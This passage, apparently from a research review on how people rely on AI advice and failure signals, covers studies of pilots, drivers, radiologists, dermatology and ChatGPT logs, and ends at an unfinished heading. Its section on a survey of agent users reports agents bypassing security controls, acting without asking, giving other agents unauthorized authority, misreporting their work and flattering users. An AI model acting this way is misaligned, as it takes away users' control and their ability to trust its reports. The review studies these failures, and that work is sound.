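Participants could win by correctly betting that an answer was wrong, so a low bet shows doubt about their ability to judge the answer, and probably about the confidence score they used to judge it, rather than distrust of the answer itself. The result is especially relevant to failure signals because a few unflagged errors made people less willing to act on later signals that were accurate. However, the group with confident errors also saw five errors in a row, and no group saw five low-confidence errors in a row, so the run of errors itself could have caused some of the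 effect.

Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in another. When the questions mixed trivia and mathematics and the confident errors occurred in only one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and 0.53 cents in the other. People may also carry distrust over to other systems. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

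The game took less than seven minutes on average, so "slow" recovery here means recovery over dozens of questions, not over weeks. Someone who consults an AI twice a week might forget a bad answer before the next visit, or might stop using the AI altogether.

### Showing a warning only when it would help

People can stop noticing a confidence score that appears with every answer, so it may not prevent the damage done by unflagged errors. Constant spoken warnings from a robot would be tiresome. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) cites an earlier experiment by Kazuo Okamura and Yamada in which people continued to over-rely on a system despite a permanent reliability indicator, but changed their behaviour when they received an additional signal at the right moment.

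Fukuchi and Yamada developed a way to choose those moments. Their software predicts how likely the user is to hand the next task to the AI, both with and without a cue about the AI's confidence. It compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success:

benefit of the cue = |*r*₀ − *p*| − |*r*₁ − *p*|,

where *p* is the AI's chance of success, *r*₀ the chance that the user relies on it without the cue, and *r*₁ the chance with the cue. The software shows the cue if the benefit is above a threshold. In one case, the AI had an 85% chance of success, and the software predicted that the user would rely on it with a probability of 35% without the cue and 66% with it. The cue would bring reliance 31 points closer to the AI's chance of success, so the software showed it, and the user correctly chose the AI.

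The researchers tested this with distorted images of letters and numbers, like those websites use to keep out bots. For each of 60 images, people either typed the characters themselves or left the image to an AI without seeing its answer first. The AI could read some styles of image well and others not at all. The researchers trained the software on the choices of 151 people who saw cues at random, and it learned to predict those choices with about 82% accuracy.

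Another 52 people saw cues that the software had selected. People with random cues made worse decisions about when to use the AI when they saw fewer cues, while the number made little difference for people with selected cues. A system can therefore leave out many cues without harm if it picks the right ones, though the experiment does not show that selected cues work better than constant ones. The researchers also did not assign people to the two methods at random, because the participants with random cues came from the earlier data collection.

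The software also made mistakes. One participant saw the AI fail on several images in a row and stopped using it. The next image had a blue background, a style the AI usually read well, and the software predicted a 96% chance that the participant would use the AI. The software showed no cue, and the participant wrongly rejected the AI. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect the software had learned to associate blue backgrounds with reliance and gave too little weight to the recent failures.

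Matching reliance to the AI's chance of success is also an imperfect goal, because a user who is less likely to succeed than the AI should rely on it every time. This flaw mattered less in the experiment because the AI's chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%.

### Different explanations at low and high trust

A system could also adapt to the user's trust. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems, along with an AI's answer and confidence score for each. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

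Those ratings were related to whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnosis when it differed from their own. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise, and rejected 68% of its right ones if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the AI add a short argument for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both additions improved decisions at the trust levels they were meant for, and generally worked better than showing the same kind of explanation every time. The researchers suggest that people who always see explanations also see many misleading ones, and may stop examining them closely.

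Most of the tests used a simulated AI, but one used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. The table covers only the questions on which people initially disagreed with the model.

| | Same help every time | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final answers right when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

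These comparisons are harder to interpret than those in a normal experiment because the explanations can change people's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may involve different people and questions from those in the other. In the tests of supporting explanations, participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, which may have encouraged them to think. A 10-second pause without any explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Telling people with low trust that "The AI is thinking..." did not help.

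The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI, and few people would want to rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction instead, such as the AI's recent accuracy and the confidence it had shown. On new sessions, their five estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. None had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either low or high trust. A detector would score 0.5 if it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were correct. A system that relied on such a detector would often give arguments for its answer to someone who already trusted it too much.

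Predicting what users will do may be easier than predicting how they feel. In the betting game, the best model predicted whether people would accept an answer with 85% accuracy, compared with 69% for making the same prediction every time. But a model that used only the AI's confidence score reached 82%, so the person's history added little.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether a particular answer was right. High trust can be justified if the AI is much better than the user. An argument for a wrong answer could also mislead someone whose doubts were correct. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that developers could use knowledge of people's trust to manipulate them, and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust.

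### When an update makes old lessons wrong

Users who have learned where an AI fails can lose that advantage when its developer updates it. Suppose an AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and all 200 errors are of a kind the user has learned to recognise. The user handles those 200 cases alone, gets 180 right, and follows the AI on the rest. A new version gets 850 cases right. The table shows two ways this could happen, and the results if the user keeps the same habits.

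| | Old version | Update with no new errors | Update with new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on the 800 cases where the user follows it | 800 | 800 | 700 |
| AI right on the 200 cases the user handles alone | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| AI right in total | 800 | 850 | 850 |
| User and AI together | 980 | 980 | 880 |

The second update makes the AI more accurate but raises the number of errors in the final decisions from 20 to 120. An update is *compatible* with what users have learned about the earlier version if it introduces few new errors.

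In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran a 150-round experiment in which they replaced an AI that was 80% accurate with one that was 85% accurate halfway through. People's results with the AI improved after a compatible update but got worse after one that introduced new kinds of error, even though the new AI was more accurate. People had spent the early rounds learning when the first version failed, and the update disrupted their performance, which later stabilised.

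The researchers also found that simply training a classifier on more data could produce a surprisingly incompatible update. Their remedy is to add a penalty during training:

training loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases that the old version got right,

where a larger *λ* makes the new version less likely to introduce errors. The cost is that it may also be less accurate overall. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, since a new error matters most to people who encounter that kind of case.

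An alternative is to show users what has changed. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a software agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava in a simple computer game. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software used the corrections to propose an updated agent. Most participants then watched the old and new agents play side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers told them that an update could make the agent worse.

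Some people watched the two agents on the board where they had made their corrections, while others watched them on the board where the agents' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse across a range of boards, the first group chose correctly 42% of the time and the second group 73%, so the first group accepted most of the harmful updates. They may have been especially optimistic because the updates followed their own corrections, unlike most software updates.

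The familiar board had one advantage. When an update improved play on that board, people who had watched demonstrations on it recognised the improvement 90% of the time, against 78% for those who had watched the board with the largest difference. Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations overall, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown which kind helped people reject bad updates.

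Developers of other AI systems could help users in the same way, by showing them examples that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. In the game, the software could find the most revealing board because the researchers had defined a score for every ball, step and patch of lava. Chatbot developers have no such score for most of what people ask, so they would have to find the new errors before warning users.

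## Experiments with pilots, drivers and doctors

Most participants in the experiments so far answered one question at a time, with no deadline and no other task. Pilots, drivers and doctors have training or long practice in their tasks, and pilots and drivers may have only seconds to react while they control a vehicle. Research on how such people respond to imperfect warnings began with alarms, long before AI advice. An alarm usually warns of a danger, such as a possible collision, rather than an AI's mistake, but the person who hears it also has to decide whether to believe it.

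### Alarms that cry wolf

After enough false alarms, people respond to the next alarm slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about nine in ten people roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and an operator responds to 75 at random. Only about 56 of those responses are to true alarms, so the operator ignores about 19 real dangers. If people generally behave this way, telling them how reliable an alarm is will reduce neglect only if they had underestimated its reliability.

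By contrast, when an alarm often misses real dangers, operators have to keep watch themselves, which takes attention away from their other work.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied both effects in student pilots. In place of flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a small display showed nearby aircraft. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half of them were on course to come too close. An automatic alert classified about three-quarters of the aircraft correctly. Twelve pilots used an alert with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve used one with a lower threshold.

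| | Equal errors | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts missed by the alert, per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms, per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error | 274 | 245 |

Sensitivity measures how well the pilots told conflicts from safe passes, where 0 is chance performance. Pilots with the lower threshold did better at both tasks, even though their alert was only slightly better at telling conflicts from safe passes. Because the alert rarely missed a conflict, they could concentrate on flying instead of watching the traffic display. The cry-wolf effect was mild, slowing their responses by about a second, and only when the tracking task was easy or the alert had an extra level for uncertain cases.

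Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large improvement in detecting conflicts. Slower responses may have helped, because it becomes clearer over time whether two aircraft will come too close. They also warn against lowering the alert threshold much further. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true, but in some real systems well below half are, and the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger there.

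### Alerts with a middle level

The same pilots also used a three-level version of the alert. It turned red or announced "conflict" when a conflict was likely, and turned amber or announced "traffic" when the case was hard to judge. The levels are much like labels of high, medium or low confidence on an AI's answers. The researchers expected the middle level to help pilots decide when to interrupt the tracking task.

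Adding a middle alert level brought no general benefit. In the first experiment, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. The middle level sped up responses to conflicts when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was difficult, possibly because an uncertain alert takes more thought than a busy pilot can spare. However, in an earlier experiment, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz found that graded alarms improved responses when the other task was difficult. Groups of twelve pilots are too small to settle the question.

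Whether the alert was spoken or visual also mattered. In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with spoken alerts, which leave the eyes free, than with colour changes, and their tracking was just as good. With the lower threshold, which produced more alerts, spoken alerts seemed to disrupt tracking slightly.

### Pilots who saw the system's confidence change

Wrong advice about ice on an aircraft can be dangerous, because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches involving ice. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing condition, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots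 with a display handled the ice worse than those with no aid, and those told what to do did worst.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested whether seeing a decision aid's confidence change would help pilots use it. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. According to a presentation published by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, the display showed the current confidence and how it had changed.

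Pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. This study is some of the best evidence that a failure signal can improve results, because it measured whether pilots kept control of the aircraft, not just whether they agreed with the aid. It also compared a signal that varies from case to case with a statement of overall reliability, which had done little to help people guessing incomes in the experiment by Behzad and colleagues.

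Confidence scores did not make the census participants in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that pilots could see from the aircraft's response whether an action had worked, so when confidence was low they could treat their first action as a trial. Someone guessing a stranger's income gets no such evidence before giving a final answer. The experiment with pilots had no group without an aid, however, so it does not show whether pilots did better with the confidence display than they would have done alone.

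### Whether drivers who know the limits act in time

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it behind other vehicles, but its sensors cannot handle every situation. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people drive the same 56-kilometre simulated motorway three times over six weeks. All used the same system but read different descriptions of it beforehand.

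| Description | Trust and acceptance over the three drives |
|---|---|
| Accurate account of the limits | Rose steadily |
| Account that left out the limits | Fell and did not recover |
| Account that included problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose |

These results are direct evidence that warning people about failures can sustain their trust, because the groups met the same failures and differed only in what they had read. But problems that drivers had read about and never experienced tended to disappear from their understanding of the system, so people may have forgotten a warning about a rare failure by the time the failure occurs.

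A continuous display does not depend on the user's memory. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers supervise a simulated self-driving car in snow. Those who saw a display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive took control faster when necessary. They said they trusted the car less, yet they spent more time looking away from the road, apparently because they relied on the display for some of the monitoring. That would be risky if the display missed a failure, because the driver might be looking elsewhere.

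In a similar simulator study, *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues also found that showing uncertainty led to safer takeovers. But the visual display added to drivers' workload and interfered with their other task.

Even drivers who know about a limit and are watching the road may not act in time. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers on a track in cars with highly reliable automation that still needed supervision. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent this.

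The researchers conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they probably expected it to respond. At 100 km/h, a driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will brake travels another 56 metres. A driver who knows that the system may miss stationary objects therefore still has to recognise quickly that it will miss this one. A warning at that moment could help, but a system that has not detected the object may have no basis for giving one.

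### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Radiologists usually have more time than drivers, but combining the AI's judgement with their own is harder. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays on software much like their usual tools. An AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays gave a probability for each possible condition. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. The researchers then measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

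The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling patients with a condition from those without it. An ideal combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's own would have scored 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's and made radiologists about 4% slower, but did not make their estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

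Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it showed them a probability in the middle of the range. A probability near 50% is a failure signal, because it means the AI cannot tell whether the condition is present, but it still misled the radiologists who saw it.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combined the two sources of evidence perfectly. They expressed each estimate as the odds that a condition was present:

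log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who gave both sources their full weight would have *b* = *d* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% and the AI provides entirely new evidence that should triple the odds. The estimate should rise to 43%, but with these weights it rises only to 28%.

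Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but should not make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI. The estimate still moves in the right direction, but not far enough, so any decision that changes as a result improves. The harm came from a second error, in which radiologists treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

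Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, considers the patient's history and estimates a 30% chance of disease. The AI shows 40%, which is higher than it shows for most healthy patients, so the radiologist raises the estimate. But the AI responded to the same shadow, which the radiologist had already taken into account. If the AI usually shows 60% for shadows like this, its 40% is mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

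When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although perfectly combining the AI's evidence with their own would have lowered them. The next table groups their assessments by what would happen if someone treated the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which counts as 0% or 100%.

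| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of assessments | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points |
| Moves the right way but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 points |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points |

Agarwal and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that radiologists fear liability and so raise their estimates when the AI shows a higher number but never lower them. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. The results also held under several other definitions of the right answer, which matters because the specialists' average opinion may sometimes be wrong.

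### Giving each case to one side

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better to let either the AI or the radiologist decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide cases between them for one condition, airspace opacity, using only the AI's probability. They assumed that a radiologist's time cost $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing the condition.

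When a missed condition cost less than $100, the AI handled almost every case. When the cost was very high, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's probability. The division of cases that led to the least harm from wrong decisions also saved $4.90 in radiologists' time per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray. Even where seeing the AI's probability had made radiologists more accurate, the AI did better alone.

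This adds a condition to ordinary deferral, since the AI hands its uncertain cases to a radiologist and also withholds its probability. For these radiologists, the failure signal was more useful for deciding who should read the X-ray than as information to show them.

The case for dividing the work depends on the radiologists' two errors in combining evidence. If they combined it perfectly, the best policy would have them use the AI's probability whenever they took part. Better training might therefore change the best policy, although the radiologists had already studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output. The researchers calculated the division from recorded decisions and did not try it in a hospital, where radiologists who knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI might read them differently. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, whereas a real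 X-ray may show several. A hospital would need a way to assign a patient whose X-ray is clear for one condition and doubtful for another.

### Explanations of skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with the public. (*Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.) The 623 members of the public each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw its answer with a confidence level. Others saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

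| What the public saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall because the AI was usually right. If these effects stayed the same, the plain answer with its confidence level would do better than written explanations once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. But the confidence level gave little protection, since people who saw it still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

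The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they had to name the skin disease themselves. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and its advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them from it. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu tells Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's answer against it, while other people may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

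The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, though the claim may be true. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, so wrong advice could change many of their answers from one wrong disease to another without affecting the score. Low accuracy also distorts the study's measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. With two such cases of average difficulty, about 78% of physicians who ignored the AI completely would count as deferential.

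A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task better supports the role of expertise. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. But medical training does not always prevent overreliance, as the ChatGPT trial described by NEJM Clinician showed.

Physicians' accuracy improved 8 points less with written explanations than with the plain answer, a difference that could be chance. However, the explanations helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without the AI. This could be useful because a physician who recognises a doubtful diagnosis can order a test or refer the patient to a specialist.

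Specialists may get more from explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with an AI's answers alone and 82.7% with explanations added. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people made a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's answer. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. The researchers therefore recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The evidence for this is modest, because the order did not significantly affect final accuracy among physicians or the public, and the increase in deference among the public was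 not significant.

### Professionals compared with online participants

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, while the people in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues followed it almost everywhere. A radiologist can compare the AI's answer with their own reading of the X-ray, but someone who cannot remember the colour of a uniform has nothing to compare it with. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. Those who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

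Paying people for accuracy had helped them in the film experiments, but offering some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accurate estimates did not significantly change the results. The radiologists' errors probably came from the difficulty of combining two overlapping opinions, which extra effort does little to reduce.

Professionals can also use information that the AI lacks. A pilot can feel how the aircraft responds, and a radiologist can read that a patient has had a cough for weeks. An experiment that removes such information makes professionals more like online participants. The physicians in the skin study, for example, worked from a photograph, without a medical history or physical examination.

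Pilots and drivers, however, have less attention to spare for a failure signal than online participants, who can study a confidence score for as long as they need. A pilot who looks at one has to stop watching something else, so a detailed signal that improves decisions on a website could worsen decisions in a cockpit or a car.

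## Evidence from systems in use

Records of real use can reveal failures that are too rare to show up in an experiment. If an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, the mistake probably won't appear in an experiment in which 200 people each see 20 answers. A service that gives a million answers a day will make it about 100 times daily. Such records can also cover months or years of use by people who have other work to do and can stop using the system whenever they like.

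Systems in use provide much weaker evidence of what a warning achieves, because they do not show what the same people would have done without it. Suppose a company adds confidence labels to its chatbot and complaints fall by a fifth. The labels may have helped, but the company may also have improved the model that month, or its least satisfied customers may have left. The company could find out by showing the labels to a random half of its users, but none of the field evidence below comes from such a comparison. In the field, someone also has to work out which answers were wrong, whereas experimenters usually know this in advance.

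### Failures that leave no trace in chat records

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats without their names.

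Checking one conversation properly can take a lot of research, so the researchers used newer AI models as annotators, in two stages:

1. Three models tagged each conversation with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 received a summary of the tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether the AI had failed and whether the user had reacted.

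A failure was *visible* if the user corrected the AI, complained or repeated the request, and *invisible* if the user did none of these. Mixed conversations contained both kinds of failure.

| Verdict | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 37,443 | |
| Visible failure | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible failure | 49,368 | 79% |

In the most common pattern, the conversation stopped before the user got what they needed. The next two most common were the AI answering a different question from the one the user meant, and the AI confidently giving a wrong answer that the user accepted. Each of these three was more common than all the visible failures combined.

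"Invisible" here means invisible to someone who reads the record; the user may still have noticed the failure. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, and a user who spots an error and leaves produces the same record as one who believes the answer. Among longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That figure is probably a better guide to how often people miss or ignore a failure when they have an opportunity to respond, although people who keep chatting may differ from those who leave.

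The overall failure rate of 63% is less certain. Opus and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 94% of a test sample, but both worked from the same summaries of tags. When they read the conversations instead, they agreed on 86%. They also often disagreed about whether a conversation contained a factual error (their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The published totals are also hard to reconcile. Visible and mixed failures add up to 13,189. If these were half of the failures in longer conversations, those conversations contained at most about 26,400 failures. The remaining failures, at least 36,200, would be among the roughly 63,000 single-message conversations, a failure rate of at least 57%. But the rate was 41.7% in a sample of 2,000 single-message conversations that the researchers used for a second test.

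In that test, Potts and Sudhof gave the same 2,000 messages to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell below 10%. They add that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design practically guaranteed this, because the users had written their only message years before the new answers existed and could not react to them. The test is evidence that newer models fail less often, but it provides almost no evidence about whether today's users notice the failures.

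These records complicate the case for using warnings to sustain trust. The experiments on algorithm aversion showed that people turn away from a system after they see it make mistakes, but unnoticed mistakes don't have this effect. A failure signal that exposed unnoticed mistakes would help people reject wrong answers, but it might also make them use the system less by showing them many more failures than they would have found themselves.

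A failure predictor trained on users' complaints would learn from a small, unrepresentative share of failures. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see that it doesn't work. A predictor trained on them might be good at spotting broken code but poor at spotting invented historical dates.

### What users of AI agents notice and forgive

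People who delegate a whole task to an agent see even less of how it reaches its result. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss agents to identify 23 ways in which agents depart from what their users expect, such as changing files outside the task and reporting work they never did. The study leaves out cases in which an agent could not do the task, so its findings are about agents' conduct more than their accuracy.

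In July and August 2026, they surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each person read descriptions and short scenarios for five of the 23 failures and said whether they had experienced each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Between 14 and 17 people rated each failure, so the figures for any single failure are rough.

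Failures that people considered more serious also tended to be ones they considered harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. The failures that were both serious and hard to notice included:

- bypassing a security control
- taking a consequential step without asking
- giving other agents more work or authority than the user allowed
- misreporting what the agent had done.

Bypassing a security control scored 4.2 for seriousness and only 2.1 for willingness to delegate again. At the other extreme, asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.9 for seriousness. Excessive confidence was among the most familiar failures, experienced by 13 of the 17 people who rated it. Only 5 of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, though this figure may be low partly because people had not noticed when it happened.

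People who had experienced a failure were more forgiving of it than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They rated it 0.6 points less serious and 0.5 points easier to notice, and were 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this with a known pattern in risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. If that explains the difference, a written warning could put people off more than the failure itself would. Similarly, the drivers who read about cruise control problems that never occurred started with lower trust, which rose as they drove.

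However, the survey cannot establish this. Its participants were still using agents, most of them every day, so it missed anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure. Participants could also report only the failures they had noticed, which would make failures seem easier to notice than they are.

People who are willing to delegate again may also have changed how they work. One participant threw away an agent's changes, redid the repair by hand, and then started checking every change instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet this person rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Across the survey, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions. After an agent had misreported its work, people tended to check its output by hand. A company that counted only returning users would consider these people loyal and miss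 the extra work they were doing.

Simply asking people about failures also gives an incomplete record. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure of this kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it.

### Surveys of trust and use

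Larger surveys measure attitudes among people who may use AI only occasionally. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG funded the work.

| | Willing to trust AI | Use AI regularly |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 46% | 66% |
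| Advanced economies | 39% | 58% |
| Emerging economies | 57% | 80% |

Trust and use were both higher in emerging economies, so the two are probably related. But use exceeded trust by about 20 percentage points in both groups of countries, so at least about 20% of all respondents must use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Some may find it useful enough for tasks where mistakes matter little. Others may feel they have no choice, as half of employees said they would be left behind if they did not use AI.

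Despite low trust, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The survey does not establish that the lack of evaluation caused the mistakes, since people can also make mistakes after checking. The answers were also self-reported. Employers' records might differ, because more than half of employees said they avoided revealing when they had used AI for their work.

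The word "trust" can also refer to different things. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes willingness to trust AI as, for example, willingness to rely on its output or to share information with it. The first is close to intended reliance, and the second may depend mostly on privacy. People also had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. Warning that an answer may be wrong does not address the concerns of someone who worries mainly about where their data goes.

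For these reasons, survey results are a poor way to judge whether a failure signal helps people reject wrong answers.

### Deferral and alerts in medicine

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by having the AI pass uncertain cases to a doctor, which does not depend on how the doctor feels about the AI. Raghu and colleagues, with retinal photographs, and Agarwal and colleagues, with chest X-rays, both calculated the benefit of dividing cases between doctors and an AI from judgements that doctors had already made. These calculations do not show whether the arrangement works in practice. A *prospective* study would test this by applying the arrangement to patients as they arrive and following up those the AI had cleared.

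The difference matters because deferral changes the doctors' work. Suppose a screening programme takes 10,000 scans, of which 60 show cancer. An AI clears 5,000 of them, including 2 with cancer, and passes the rest to doctors. The doctors now see cancer in about one scan in 86 instead of one in 167, and have twice as long for each scan. They might find more of the 58 cancers as a result, but they might also start to treat every scan as suspicious and order needless biopsies. Old readings can show how many cancers the AI would have cleared by mistake, provided that the hospital knows which patients later turned out to have cancer, but they can't show either of these changes, because the doctors made them when they were reading every scan.

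Hospital software also produces alerts, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, and it can record how often doctors override them. That rate alone doesn't show how well doctors use the alerts. Suppose the software gives 1,000 alerts, only 50 of them about a real danger, and doctors override 900, or 90%. The 100 alerts they follow could include all 50 real dangers, or only about 5 if they choose at random.

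To tell the two apart, someone has to review the overridden alerts and decide which were justified. Even then, the record does not show how many dangers doctors would have caught without an alert. To find out, a hospital would have to compare its wards with similar ones where the software displayed no alerts, or introduce the alerts to its wards in a random order.

### A fatal crash outside Autopilot's design limits

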